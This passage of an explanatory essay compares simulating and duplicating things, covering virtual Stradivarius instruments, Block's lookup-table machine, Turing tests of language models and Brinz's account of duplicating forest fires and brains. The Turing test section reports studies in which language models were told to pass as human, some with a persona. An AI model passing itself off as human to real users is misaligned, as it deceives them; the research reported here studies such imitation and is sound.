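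Vergauwen and González could drop the claim that a Stradivarius sounds better and keep their argument from origin, because a new violin has a different origin however good it is. But this would weaken their analogy with intelligence. They say that intelligence depends on biological conditions as the performance of a Stradivarius depends on Stradivari's methods and materials. If other makers get an equally good performance from other wood, the performance does not depend on those materials, and by analogy intelligence might not depend on biological materials either.

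The studies also expose a weakness in the listening test that MESSIAH passes, in which judges have to say which performance comes from the Stradivarius. In Paris, listeners heard clear differences in projection between violins but could not tell old instruments from new. So judges can hear that two instruments sound quite different without knowing which is the Stradivarius. MESSIAH could pass by sounding like a good violin, even if it did not sound much like the Stradivarius it was competing with. A better test of likeness would let the judges hear the Stradivarius first, and then ask which of two further performances came from the same instrument.

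### Replaying notes and learning from them

MESSIAH now has a commercial counterpart. In early 2019 the sound company e-instruments recorded the "Vesuvius", a 1727 Stradivarius, in the concert hall of Cremona's violin museum. Police closed the surrounding streets, and the engineers repeated a recording if a dog barked. Popular Science's *Inside the extraordinary experiment to save the Stradivarius sound* describes a violinist playing scales one note at a time, at different speeds and volumes, in front of 32 microphones. After five weeks the engineers had a million sound files from the Vesuvius and three other old instruments.

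The Strad's *Native Instruments' 'Stradivari Violin' uses tones captured at Cremona's Museo del Violino* (2020) describes the resulting software, which plays back these notes when a user presses keys on an electronic keyboard. It offers 20 *articulations*, or ways of playing a note, and blends recordings made at different volumes. Unlike the simplest version of MESSIAH, it can play music that nobody performed in Cremona, because it stores notes instead of whole pieces. But it still depends on what the engineers recorded. If a composer wants the sound of a mute on the bridge, someone has to record the violin again with a mute or find a way to fake the sound.

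A program can also learn from recordings without storing them as notes to replay. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VIOLET*, trained a neural network to produce violin sound from a list of notes, a technique for each note (such as plucking or a trill) and a loudness curve. The network receives no description of a string or a bridge. During training it receives a compressed recording, *z*₀, mixed with random noise, *z*₁. The mixture is (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tz*₁, where *t* runs from 0 for pure recording to 1 for pure noise, and the network learns to predict the difference *z*₁ − *z*₀. To make new sound, it starts with pure noise and removes the predicted difference in 30 small steps, guided by the notes, techniques and loudness.

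Only about 50 of the roughly 161 hours of training audio came from real violins. Another 35 came from Joshua Bell Violin, a commercial virtual instrument whose maker, Embertone, employs one of VIOLET's co-authors. Those 35 hours had more influence than their length suggests, because the training procedure drew 60 per cent of its examples from them at first and 40 per cent later. The real recordings had no labels for technique, so VIOLET learned from software how a labelled staccato or trill should sound, which means it is partly imitating simulated violins.

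Tian and colleagues played excerpts to 15 listeners, who were professional musicians or knew violin technique well. In excerpts with a single technique, the listeners recognised plucked notes 93 per cent of the time from VIOLET and 86 per cent from the commercial Joshua Bell Violin. For staccato, the figures were 96 and 85 per cent. They rated the two about equally natural, but rated Joshua Bell Violin higher for audio quality and for following the loudness curve. In longer excerpts with several techniques, no difference between the two was statistically significant, although with so few listeners a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. VIOLET was rated clearly higher than an earlier neural system, ViolinDiff, for audio quality and clarity of technique.

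None of the excerpts came from a live violinist, so the ratings measure how close VIOLET came to the software that supplied much of its training data, not to a real violin. An automatic comparison with about 34 hours of real recordings gives some idea of how close it came to a real violin. Joshua Bell Violin scored 0.43, VIOLET 0.51 and ViolinDiff 0.67, with lower scores meaning a closer match. A version of VIOLET trained only on synthetic sound also scored 0.51, so including real recordings in the training made almost no difference on this measure.

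### Computing the wood and the air

*MIT engineers' virtual violin produces realistic sounds* (Chu, 2026) describes a program that calculates a violin's sound from the instrument's physical structure. A violin maker could use it to predict how an instrument would sound with a thinner back. The Cremona software can't do this because it has no recording of that violin, and VIOLET can't because it has no input for thickness.

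The engineers began with 600 X-ray slices of a violin Stradivari made in 1715. From these they built a three-dimensional model and divided it into millions of tiny cubes called *elements*. Each element has a material, such as maple, spruce or steel, and equations of stress and motion determine how it moves when its neighbours push or pull on it. The engineers divided about a cubic metre of the surrounding air in the same way. When the program stretches a virtual string and lets it go, the vibration spreads through the wood and into the air, where the program calculates the sound. For a fingered note, the program also holds the string still where a finger would press. The engineers used the program to play a few bars of a Bach fugue and of "Daisy Bell", the first song a computer sang.

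Earlier work gives some reason to trust this kind of model. Pyrkosz and Van Karsen (2014), in *Coupled vibro-acoustic model of the Titian stradivari violin*, modelled the same 1715 instrument and compared the results with measurements of the real one. The frequencies at which the modelled structure vibrated most readily were within 5 per cent of the measured values, and the strength of the sound at the main peaks was within 1.5 decibels. Because they had adjusted the model to fit some of those measurements, not all of the agreement counts as successful prediction. Asada (2026), in *Numerical simulation of the acoustic radiation of a Stradivari violin*, added string tension and found good agreement with laser measurements.

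When the MIT engineers changed the thickness of the back plate or the type of wood in their model, they heard clear differences in the sound. Nobody can check these predictions against the 1715 violin, because they describe instruments that do not exist. A maker would have to build one and listen. Still, there is good reason to expect the model to keep working after such changes, because the same laws govern thick and thin pieces of maple. The engineers hope that makers will use the model to try out designs before carving them.

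### Why bowing is harder than plucking

The MIT violin's strings can be plucked but not bowed. A plucking finger lets go of the string, so the program needs only the string's starting position to calculate everything that follows. A bow stays on the string, and the force it exerts at each moment depends on how the string is already moving.

Players coat the bow hair with rosin to make it grip. The bow carries the string sideways until the string pulls back too hard for the grip to hold, and the string then slips back until the bow catches it again. The slip is quick because friction drops once the string starts to slide. On an open A string, this cycle repeats about 440 times a second. Hermann von Helmholtz described the pattern in 1863. In *Helmholtz motion*, the string slips once per cycle, which produces the steady tone of a well-played violin. If the distance from the bridge to the bow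 is a fraction β of the string's length, the string ideally sticks to the bow for 1 − β of each cycle, so a bow one-tenth of the way from the bridge should hold it 90 per cent of the time. With too little bow force the string slips several times per cycle, and with too much the motion becomes irregular and the sound raucous.

Beigi and Conneely (2026), in *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model*, explain why this is awkward to compute. In their simulation, the small piece of string under the bow has a mass of about a millionth of a kilogram. If the program works out its next movement using the friction from one time step earlier, the string's speed jumps by several metres per second and the bow never catches it, whatever the force. The program therefore has to find the friction and the speed together, by solving

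*v* + *a*φ(*v*) = *v*\*

at every step. Here *v* is the string's speed relative to the bow, φ is the friction at that speed, *a* increases with the force of the bow, and *v*\* is the relative speed the string would have if the bow exerted no force. At high force the equation can have more than one solution, and the program keeps the one that continues what the string was already doing, whether sticking or slipping. Solved in this way, the simulated strings stuck to the bow for 89.1 per cent of each cycle.

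### A table and its pupil

Keeping a simulated string sounding through a whole stroke is a separate problem from getting it to sound. Beigi and Conneely, of Columbia University, ran their simulated A string at every combination of 33 bow forces and 33 bow speeds and recorded the resulting type of motion in a table. Only 118 of the 1,089 combinations produced Helmholtz motion. They then used a simple rule to steer the bow, adjusting it in small steps towards the nearest playable setting in the table.

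They also trained small neural networks to copy the rule's decisions. Unlike the rule, a network continually receives information about the string's motion, including how much of the time the string sticks to the bow. The first network, trained on 15,000 examples, kept the string in Helmholtz motion for 94.8 per cent of the control steps in an ordinary stroke. It also learned to press harder as the stroke went on, which is necessary because in the model a given force at the player's end of the bow has less effect towards the tip.

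When the table was correct, the networks never did better than the rule. In 160 comparisons covering 40 pitches on the four strings, the rule did better in 151 and tied in 9. Beigi and Conneely then reduced the friction between bow and string so that the table no longer matched the string. In conditions where the rule produced Helmholtz motion less than 60 per cent of the time, it averaged 41.9 per cent and the network averaged 74.4 per cent. Where the rule produced it more than 90 per cent of the time, the rule averaged 98.2 per cent and the network 90.9 per cent.

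Even with normal friction, the table wrongly listed 57 cells as unplayable because the simulation had not run long enough for the string to settle. The rule entered these cells in only 2 of 593 steps, both times while moving towards other cells. The networks spent a fifth of their steps there and produced Helmholtz motion in 82 per cent of them. About 70 per cent of those visits came from strokes that began with an extremely light, slow bow, which no player would use, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary playing.

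The networks' ability to respond to the string can't fully explain why they did better than the rule, which relied only on its table. When Beigi and Conneely retrained networks without the information about the string's motion, performance fell significantly on two strings and rose on a third. One success under changed friction also doesn't show that learned models can generally be trusted outside their training range.

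The simulated string has rigid ends and no violin attached. The simulation agrees with established theory about the maximum bow force a player can use, but it conflicts with measurements on real strings about the minimum. In the simulation, the minimum force rises in proportion to bow speed. In an experiment that Beigi and Conneely discuss, Schoonderwaldt, Guettler and Askenfelt found that it did not depend on bow speed, although they mostly bowed more slowly. Other research suggests that the minimum depends on tiny movements of the bridge, which the simulation's rigid ends leave out. If so, the wooden body affects how a violinist has to play as well as what the audience hears.

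### What the player feels

Violinists judge a violin partly by touch. In *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation*, Wollman, Fritz and colleagues (2014) had 20 violinists rate five violins under three conditions, in an order that varied between players. They played normally, with earmuffs and white noise masking the sound, and with vibrating rings masking the vibrations that the left hand normally feels. Both hearing and touch affected the ratings, though how much each mattered varied with the player and the violin. The qualities rated included responsiveness, meaning how immediately the violin reacts to the pressure and speed of the bow. The Indianapolis players had also rated response and ease of playing, and scored the new violins significantly higher than the old on both. The differences in tone colour and projection were not significant.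 MESSIAH's judges listened through headphones, so they could not test how a violin feels or responds to the bow.

The Cremona software responds to a keyboard and can switch to a louder recording when the user asks for one, but it has no bow that the player can feel catching the string. VIOLET's inputs do not include bow force or speed. A similar network might learn how a violin responds if trained on measurements of the bow and the instrument's vibrations, and it would then be most reliable for the kinds of playing those measurements covered.

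Computing the physics is the most promising of the three methods, because the calculation already includes many of the forces and vibrations that a player would feel. The MIT violin does not yet include a bow, and the Columbia model has a bow and string but no body. Beigi and Conneely intend to build a complete simulated violin, with soft fingertips and a bow that can change direction, but have not yet attempted it. Even then, a player would feel nothing until someone connected the program to a motorised bow and a vibrating neck. The program would also have to keep up with the player, since violinists complain of a delay between the bow's movement and the sound in unresponsive violins.

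## A machine that looks up every answer

If MESSIAH only stores recordings, a judge can expose it by asking for a piece it has no recording of. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine that no judge could expose this way, because it already stores a reply to anything a judge might type.

Block starts with all the strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Their number is finite because typing speed and English vocabulary are limited. A team of programmers picks out the *sensible strings*, in which at least one of the two parties always replies reasonably, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine only has to search these strings. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the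 strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one and types the fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

### What the machine refutes

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The word "capacity" makes this view harder to refute than the claim that anything that passes a test is intelligent. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that a machine hitting random keys could pass by an astronomically unlikely accident, but it would not have the capacity to respond sensibly. An intelligent person who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, could fail a test and still have that capacity. It is hard to see how an actor with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to have some.

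Block's machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that neither the right behaviour nor the capacity for it makes a system intelligent. On his view, which he calls *psychologism*, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Psychologism does not require a machine to think as people do. Block imagines that we trade with Martians and enjoy their films, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. In a passage that Block quotes, Turing had already asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Such a machine might lose the imitation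 game because of its strange manner. Turing called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. He therefore treated success in the game as evidence of thought, but did not treat failure as evidence against it.

### Whose intelligence it is

If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it in the table. Block writes that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his games are brilliant though he contributes nothing to them.

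One objection is that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would find replies that nobody had put into it. Those replies would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be equally unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. So although the programmers explain where the good replies came from, he denies that the machine is intelligent because it only matches strings. His argument is stronger than Vergauwen and González's argument from origin because it concerns what the machine does when someone talks to it.

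He is less clear about what a machine would need instead. He says the table machine lacks "richness" of information processing, but admits he cannot say much about what this richness is. He defends this by pointing out that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This argument is enough to refute a definition, but it doesn't help us judge a system that is neither a table nor much like a person.

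McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the table clearly lacks thoughts. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a whole human mind. Programmers often speed up software by storing results in advance, and in principle an automatic procedure could keep doing this to the model until only a table remained. McDermott argues that if we credited the original program with thoughts, we should credit the table with them too, because it is an optimised version of the same program.

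A functionalist can object that a procedure may preserve every reply and still remove the states between input and output. In the original program, a single belief about rain might affect replies about gardens, picnics and umbrellas. The table has separate entries for all those conversations, and nothing in it plays the role of the belief. But McDermott's argument shows that anyone who calls the table stupid has to explain why losing such states matters, and cannot just point to how simple the search is.

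*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the fault to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. That behaviour does have some odd features. If the machine stored only one reply to each remark, it would give identical answers to any two judges who typed the same things, so McDermott notes that the judges must not compare their conversations. The machine also runs out of replies after an hour. Block replies that people would fail a long enough test too, because they die. His critics might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited time and memory. But to say this, they have to describe the mechanisms inside a person, and Block claimed that those mechanisms matter.

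### The size of the table

Nobody could build the machine. Language models handle text as *word-pieces*, short strings of letters that include many whole words. With 50,000 possible word-pieces, a conversation of 100 of them, or roughly 75 words, could go in

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

different ways. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would be full after 17 word-pieces. The bow-control table for the simulated violin string had 1,089 entries.

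The programmers could save some space by leaving out gibberish, which makes up most sequences of word-pieces. If only ten continuations made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. But they can leave gibberish out only on the machine's side, because a judge may type anything. Block also describes a version that stores a single reply to each remark, so the number of conversations depends only on what the judge can type. If the judge types half of the 100 word-pieces, this still leaves 50,000⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10²³⁵. Block's own rough estimate for an hour of conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

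Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a table could keep talking if it filled the universe. He counts only plausible English, at five bits of information per word and 200 words a minute, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. After *t* seconds there are 2ⁿ possible conversations, where *n* = 16.7*t*, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each. A table that can store *N* bits therefore lasts

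*t* = log₂*N* / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber generously allows one bit for each Planck volume, which is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A table the size of the universe could then cover about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the table would cover only 0.6 seconds more. The limit falls to 27 seconds when Shieber allows for the time signals take to travel through the table, and to 18 seconds under a stricter physical limit on storage. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a table a mile in radius would cover less than six seconds.

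Block replies that such calculations do not matter to a definition, which must hold in every possible case, not only those that physics allows. He is right about definitions, and Shieber agrees that passing a test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But someone who has talked to an actual machine for an hour wants to know about that machine. Shieber suggests treating the test as a statistical proof instead of a logical one. A physical system that passes a long, open test is almost certainly not typing at random, and it can't be a complete table, so it must produce its replies in some more compact way. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument might show that passing is not enough.

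Dennett made a related objection in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He accepted defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, provided that the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs. A long enough test rules out the table because every exchange multiplies the table's size. Dennett later called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", in a passage that Shieber quotes.

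Block points out that Dennett's condition is about how a system works inside, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. That is true, but a judge can still use a long conversation as evidence of a system's inner workings. Block also describes a robot whose computer works out what a particular person would say from a description of that person's psychological mechanisms. The robot might avoid the explosion, yet Block suggested that it would not be thinking. According to Shieber, Block has since said that this suggestion goes too far.

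A more practical objection is that a machine does not have to converse perfectly. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so Block thinks a fairly small table might do as well as they do if the programmers added tricks like those of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words, and might answer a remark about a father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a hybrid, because the hybrid would not need an entry for every conversation. Only experiments can show how well the tricks would work.

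### Turing tests of language models

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a single partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent, and they judged real people to be human more often than either. A generous judge in this version of the test can call every partner human, whereas a judge who talks to a person and a machine at once has to choose between them.

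*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the five-minute games that the researchers first described in 2025 and adds fifteen-minute games. In the five-minute games, 284 undergraduates and paid online participants played 1,023 rounds. The median conversation had eight messages in the five-minute games and 22 in the fifteen-minute games. The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it information about the game and recent news. They also told some models to play an introverted young person. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

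| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

About one in five interrogators took ELIZA for a human. Some did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI system.

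The longer games are evidence against Temtsin's suspicion that the models passed because the games were short, at least up to fifteen minutes. Comparing GPT-4.5's 73 per cent with GPT-5's 59 reveals little about the effect of time, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 and the researchers had to use another model. Meta's LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. The longer games used only online participants, and among online participants LLaMa's rate fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 in the longer ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

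Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and in half they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. They most often cited the witness's writing style to explain their verdicts, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is. The effect of the persona supports this, since GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with or without it but won twice as often with it.

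Results also vary with the setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), several people and programs chatted in groups, and the human judges identified them correctly 72 per cent of the time. The programs' messages were more than three times as long as people's, which may have helped the judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the most successful spoken-conversation system for a human in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for human speakers of English and 70 per cent for human speakers of Chinese. Most of the systems tested used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on six tasks that included conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours.

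### What a few minutes can show

A person and a machine may differ even when a judge notices no difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) argues that the outcome of a Turing test reveals more about the interrogator's limits than about machine intelligence. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55 per cent of the pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89 per cent. These judges were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar output in training, which would have given them an advantage. Even so, the conversations must have contained differences that people missed.

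A better judge would still see only a few of the machine's possible replies. Suppose a judge picks *n* questions at random from a large collection, and the machine would fail on a fraction *p* of them. The chance that it answers all *n* sensibly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An interrogator in a five-minute game sent about four messages, and a machine that would fail on half the collection has a 6 per cent chance of answering four questions sensibly. If a machine answers 1,000 questions sensibly, *p* is probably below 0.3 per cent, but that limit applies only to questions from the same collection. A thousand good answers about people's weekends don't show how often the machine would fail on other subjects, or forget by next week what it had said today.

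We need some reason to think the mechanism will keep working outside the collection before we expect good replies there. Part of the reason is how large a full lookup table would have to be. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of about 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. But 50,000 word-pieces can form 125 trillion sequences of just three, so the model could not store even one bit for each sequence. It has to use the same numbers in many different conversations, which makes it more likely that it can also handle remarks nobody has tried.

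How far this goes depends on what the model has learned. Strange remarks and attempts to derail the model may have helped interrogators because the models did worse outside ordinary conversation, but Jones and Bergen caution that the interrogators who used these tactics may simply have been more skilful.

GPTZero is a clearer case of success that did not carry over. It looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and it did well against every language model in the games. But Hager and colleagues found that it was right only 59 per cent of the time against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that works quite differently. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA in every pair. Testing GPTZero only on language models would not have revealed this weakness.

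## A simulated forest fire and a fire made of matches

Block was sure his conversation machine had the wrong kind of mechanism, but he could not say what the right kind would be. The philosopher Johannes Brinz tries to make that sort of judgement precise in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (*Synthese*, 2026). He works out his definitions on a forest fire before applying them to brains.

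### Four rules and a small forest

Brinz's forest is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change together according to fixed rules. Each cell contains 0 for empty ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree. At every step:

1. A tree with no burning neighbour stays as it is.
2. A tree with a burning neighbour catches fire.
3. A burning tree becomes empty ground.
4. Empty ground stays empty.

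A simulated forest might be four cells wide and four deep, with ten healthy trees and one already burning. A cell's only neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right of it.

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 | 1 2 0 1 | 2 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 |
| 0 2 1 1 | 0 0 2 1 | 0 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 2 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 |

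The burning tree lights the one above it and the one to its right. By step 3 only the tree in the top right corner is on fire, and it burns out at the next step. Four trees in the bottom two rows survive because empty cells cut them off. If diagonal cells also counted as neighbours, no tree would survive.

Brinz uses only some of the rules from a model by the physicists Drossel and Schwabl. According to *Phase Transitions in a Forest-Fire Model*, trees in the full model also grow back on empty ground, and in 1992 Drossel and Schwabl added a small chance that lightning sets a tree alight. The same paper notes that the three states can stand for healthy, infected and immune members of a population. The numbers alone therefore don't make this a model of fire.

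For Brinz, a model consists of a mathematical structure and an interpretation. The interpretation links each number to a measurable property, such as whether a patch of ground has a burning tree on it. It also links the rules to a causal process, such as heat from burning trees setting fire to their neighbours. Two models can give the same values for the properties but represent different causes. Classical physics and Einstein's theory give approximately the same positions for a planet, but in classical physics a force holds the planet in its orbit, while in Einstein's theory the planet follows the curvature of space.

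### A laptop, candles and matches

A simulation only has to map onto the model's mathematical states. A duplicate is any system that the model also correctly describes. Its measurable properties must match the model's states one to one and preserve their structure, which mathematicians call an *isomorphism*. It must also meet two further conditions:

- **Property condition:** the measurable properties are the ones named in the model's interpretation.
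- **Causal condition:** the causal processes named in the interpretation make those properties change.

Suppose a laptop runs the four rules. In Brinz's deliberately simplified description, it represents each cell with two capacitors, tiny components that store electric charge. If neither is charged, the cell is empty. If only the second is charged, the cell contains a tree, and if only the first is charged, the tree is burning. The capacitors change in step with the grid, so the laptop simulates the fire. But it meets neither condition, because no part of it is a tree or a flame and it doesn't use heat to move the fire from cell to cell.

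Suppose some students stand candles on a large chessboard, light one in the middle and follow the rules by hand, lighting neighbouring candles and removing those that have burned. The candles meet the property condition because they really are unlit, burning or gone, but they don't meet the causal condition because a student lights each one, rather than the heat from its neighbour.

If the students instead place matches close enough together, they need to light only one. Heat from each burning match sets fire to the next, as it does with trees. Brinz counts only this third system as a duplicate of the forest fire. He adds that no system could meet the causal condition without also meeting the property condition, since fire cannot spread through parts that cannot burn.

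This definition does not depend on how a fire started. Even if lightning started the forest fire and a student lit the matches, the match fire still meets the definition. Vergauwen and González would have to deny this, because they argue that a thing with a different origin from its target can only resemble it.

### How good a forest is a box of matches?

The College of Wooster's *Fire fronts* describes a 2015 method from Harm Rotermund's group at Dalhousie University in Canada that uses an array of matches in place of a forest. In a small laboratory project, *Fire dynamics experiments in a 1D spatial discretization* (2020), Reynoso, Fang and Musci filmed fire moving along lines of matches 6.5, 8 and 10 millimetres apart. The chemicals in the match heads made the fire spread faster, and it spread much more slowly when the experimenters turned the matches upside down.

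Spacing also matters. The flame consistently crossed gaps of 10 millimetres. On a square grid with matches 6.5 millimetres apart, diagonal neighbours are 9.2 millimetres apart, so the fire would probably spread diagonally too and burn the four trees that survived in the worked example.

Brinz replies to this kind of mismatch by pointing out that no natural system fits a model exactly. He follows the philosopher Michael Weisberg in treating a margin of error as part of the model, and a duplicate has to stay within the margin that we would accept for the forest itself. By that standard, well-spaced matches might be a good duplicate for predicting which trees will burn, but a poor one for predicting how quickly.

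When Reynoso and colleagues tilted the board, the fire spread faster. The program's four rules do not include slope, so the simulated fire would behave as before unless someone rewrote the program. The matches respond to the tilt because they are really burning. A duplicate can therefore reveal effects that the modeler left out. Some of those effects will be misleading, though, because matches have chemical tips, unlike trees.

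### Two hearts and two countries

Researchers have 3D-printed hearts from human tissue. These hearts have the same types of cells as a natural heart and a similar anatomy, but they can't function as one. They have almost nothing in common with an artificial heart made of metal and ceramics. Brinz thinks both are duplicates, the artificial heart relative to models of fluid flow and the printed one relative to models of anatomy and the immune system. Someone with heart failure needs the artificial heart, while a printed heart would be more useful to a researcher studying how the immune system reacts to heart tissue.

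According to Brinz, a copy depends on a model, but nobody has to formulate that model. People can therefore copy things without writing equations. A lazy student playing with matches duplicates a forest fire just as much as a diligent one does, because the same model correctly describes both students' fires.

Brinz also considers the objection that the forest-fire model would make Germany a duplicate of Portugal. Relative to the model, a fire in northern Germany duplicates one in western Portugal. The model leaves out railways, cities and mountains, so adding them should make no difference, and the whole of Germany would then seem to duplicate Portugal. Brinz replies that a model represents something only if we can use it to reason about that thing, and the forest-fire model lets us draw conclusions about a fire in Portugal but not about the country itself.

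A harder question is who decides which properties are relevant. Brinz says that separating relevant causes from irrelevant details is an empirical task for scientists. But he also quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who says that we must always ask to whom the details are relevant, and "for what purposes". The two statements are compatible if someone sets the purpose before scientists run experiments. Once a surgeon has said that the device must pump blood, scientists can test which of its properties affect the pumping.

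People can't use a test to choose the purpose, however, and in arguments about minds they often disagree about it. A company that wants a machine to answer customers' questions can judge it by a model of conversation. Someone who wants to know whether the machine feels pain needs a model of pain, and people disagree about whether such a model should include neurons. Brinz's definition makes it easier to see what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle which model to use.

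### Duplicating a computation

Perhaps a copy of the brain needs to reproduce only the brain's computations, not its chemistry. Brinz accepts that computation is medium-independent, so he relaxes both conditions for this case. Any measurable property can represent a variable, and any physical process can carry out the rules, as long as they fit the pattern the model describes.

A simple example is a logic gate that gives an "on" signal only when both of its inputs are on. In an electronic gate, a high voltage can stand for "on", while in a magnetic gate, downward magnetisation might. The magnetic gate duplicates the electronic one relative to a model of the gate's logic, but not relative to a model of the electronic gate's currents.

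A duplicate must still have the structure that the model requires. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A machine with one tape can simulate a machine with two, but it does not duplicate it, because the model of the two-tape machine requires two separate tapes. A duplicate must also change in proportion to the model. If a variable in the model rises by 50 per cent, something measurable in the duplicate must rise by 50 per cent, just as a real forest fire must grow by that much if the model predicts it.

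These demands exclude most of the neural networks now in use. In such a network, each artificial neuron calculates its activation, *a*, from the activations of the neurons that feed into it:

*a* = φ(*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here the *x*s are the incoming activations, each *w* is a *weight* that sets the strength of a connection, and φ is a simple function, often one that replaces a negative total with zero. Digital computers usually store each weight in 32 capacitors, one for the sign, eight for a power of two and 23 for the digits. If a charged capacitor stands for 1, the standard code uses seven charged capacitors for a weight of 0.75, eight for 1.5 and only two for 3, so the total charge does not rise in step with the weight.

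Brinz concludes that the computer simulates the network without duplicating it. The computer also has the wrong structure, since the capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones.

Schaffland and Schöning's Mechanical Neural Network, a teaching device that Brinz describes, qualifies as a duplicate of a very simple network. It has wooden levers joined by strings and pulleys. The distance a lever moves corresponds to an activation, and the position of a pulley to a weight.

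Some analogue chips might qualify too. They can represent activations with continuous voltages and weights with *memristors*, components whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through them. Brinz matches each weight to a memristor's resistance, although conductance, the inverse of resistance, would usually be a better match. The current through a component equals voltage times conductance, and currents add where wires meet, so the circuit can physically do the formula's multiplication and addition. The chip's neurons and memristors would also have to be connected as the network specifies. These chips usually have far fewer parts than the largest networks, so Brinz suggests them only as candidates for duplicating small networks.

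### Six criteria for a brain

Duplicating the brain's biology is much more demanding. Brinz takes as his example a 2008 model by Izhikevich and Edelman of the mammalian cortex and thalamus. It has a million neurons, each with two equations, and half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons, each with four. That makes more than two billion equations. Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model on 60 processors, which simulated the brain in Brinz's sense. To duplicate it, a system would have to meet at least six criteria:

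1. It has vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons, such as the right capacitance, voltage and current, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes of voltage.
3. Its activity depends on the transport of ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts can change in strength over both short and long periods.
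6. The parts are connected in the right way.

Brinz thinks existing devices already meet each of these requirements separately, except perhaps the last. These devices include silicon neurons and synapses that combine electronics with living cells. No single machine comes close to meeting all the requirements, and he expects closer study of the brain would add more.

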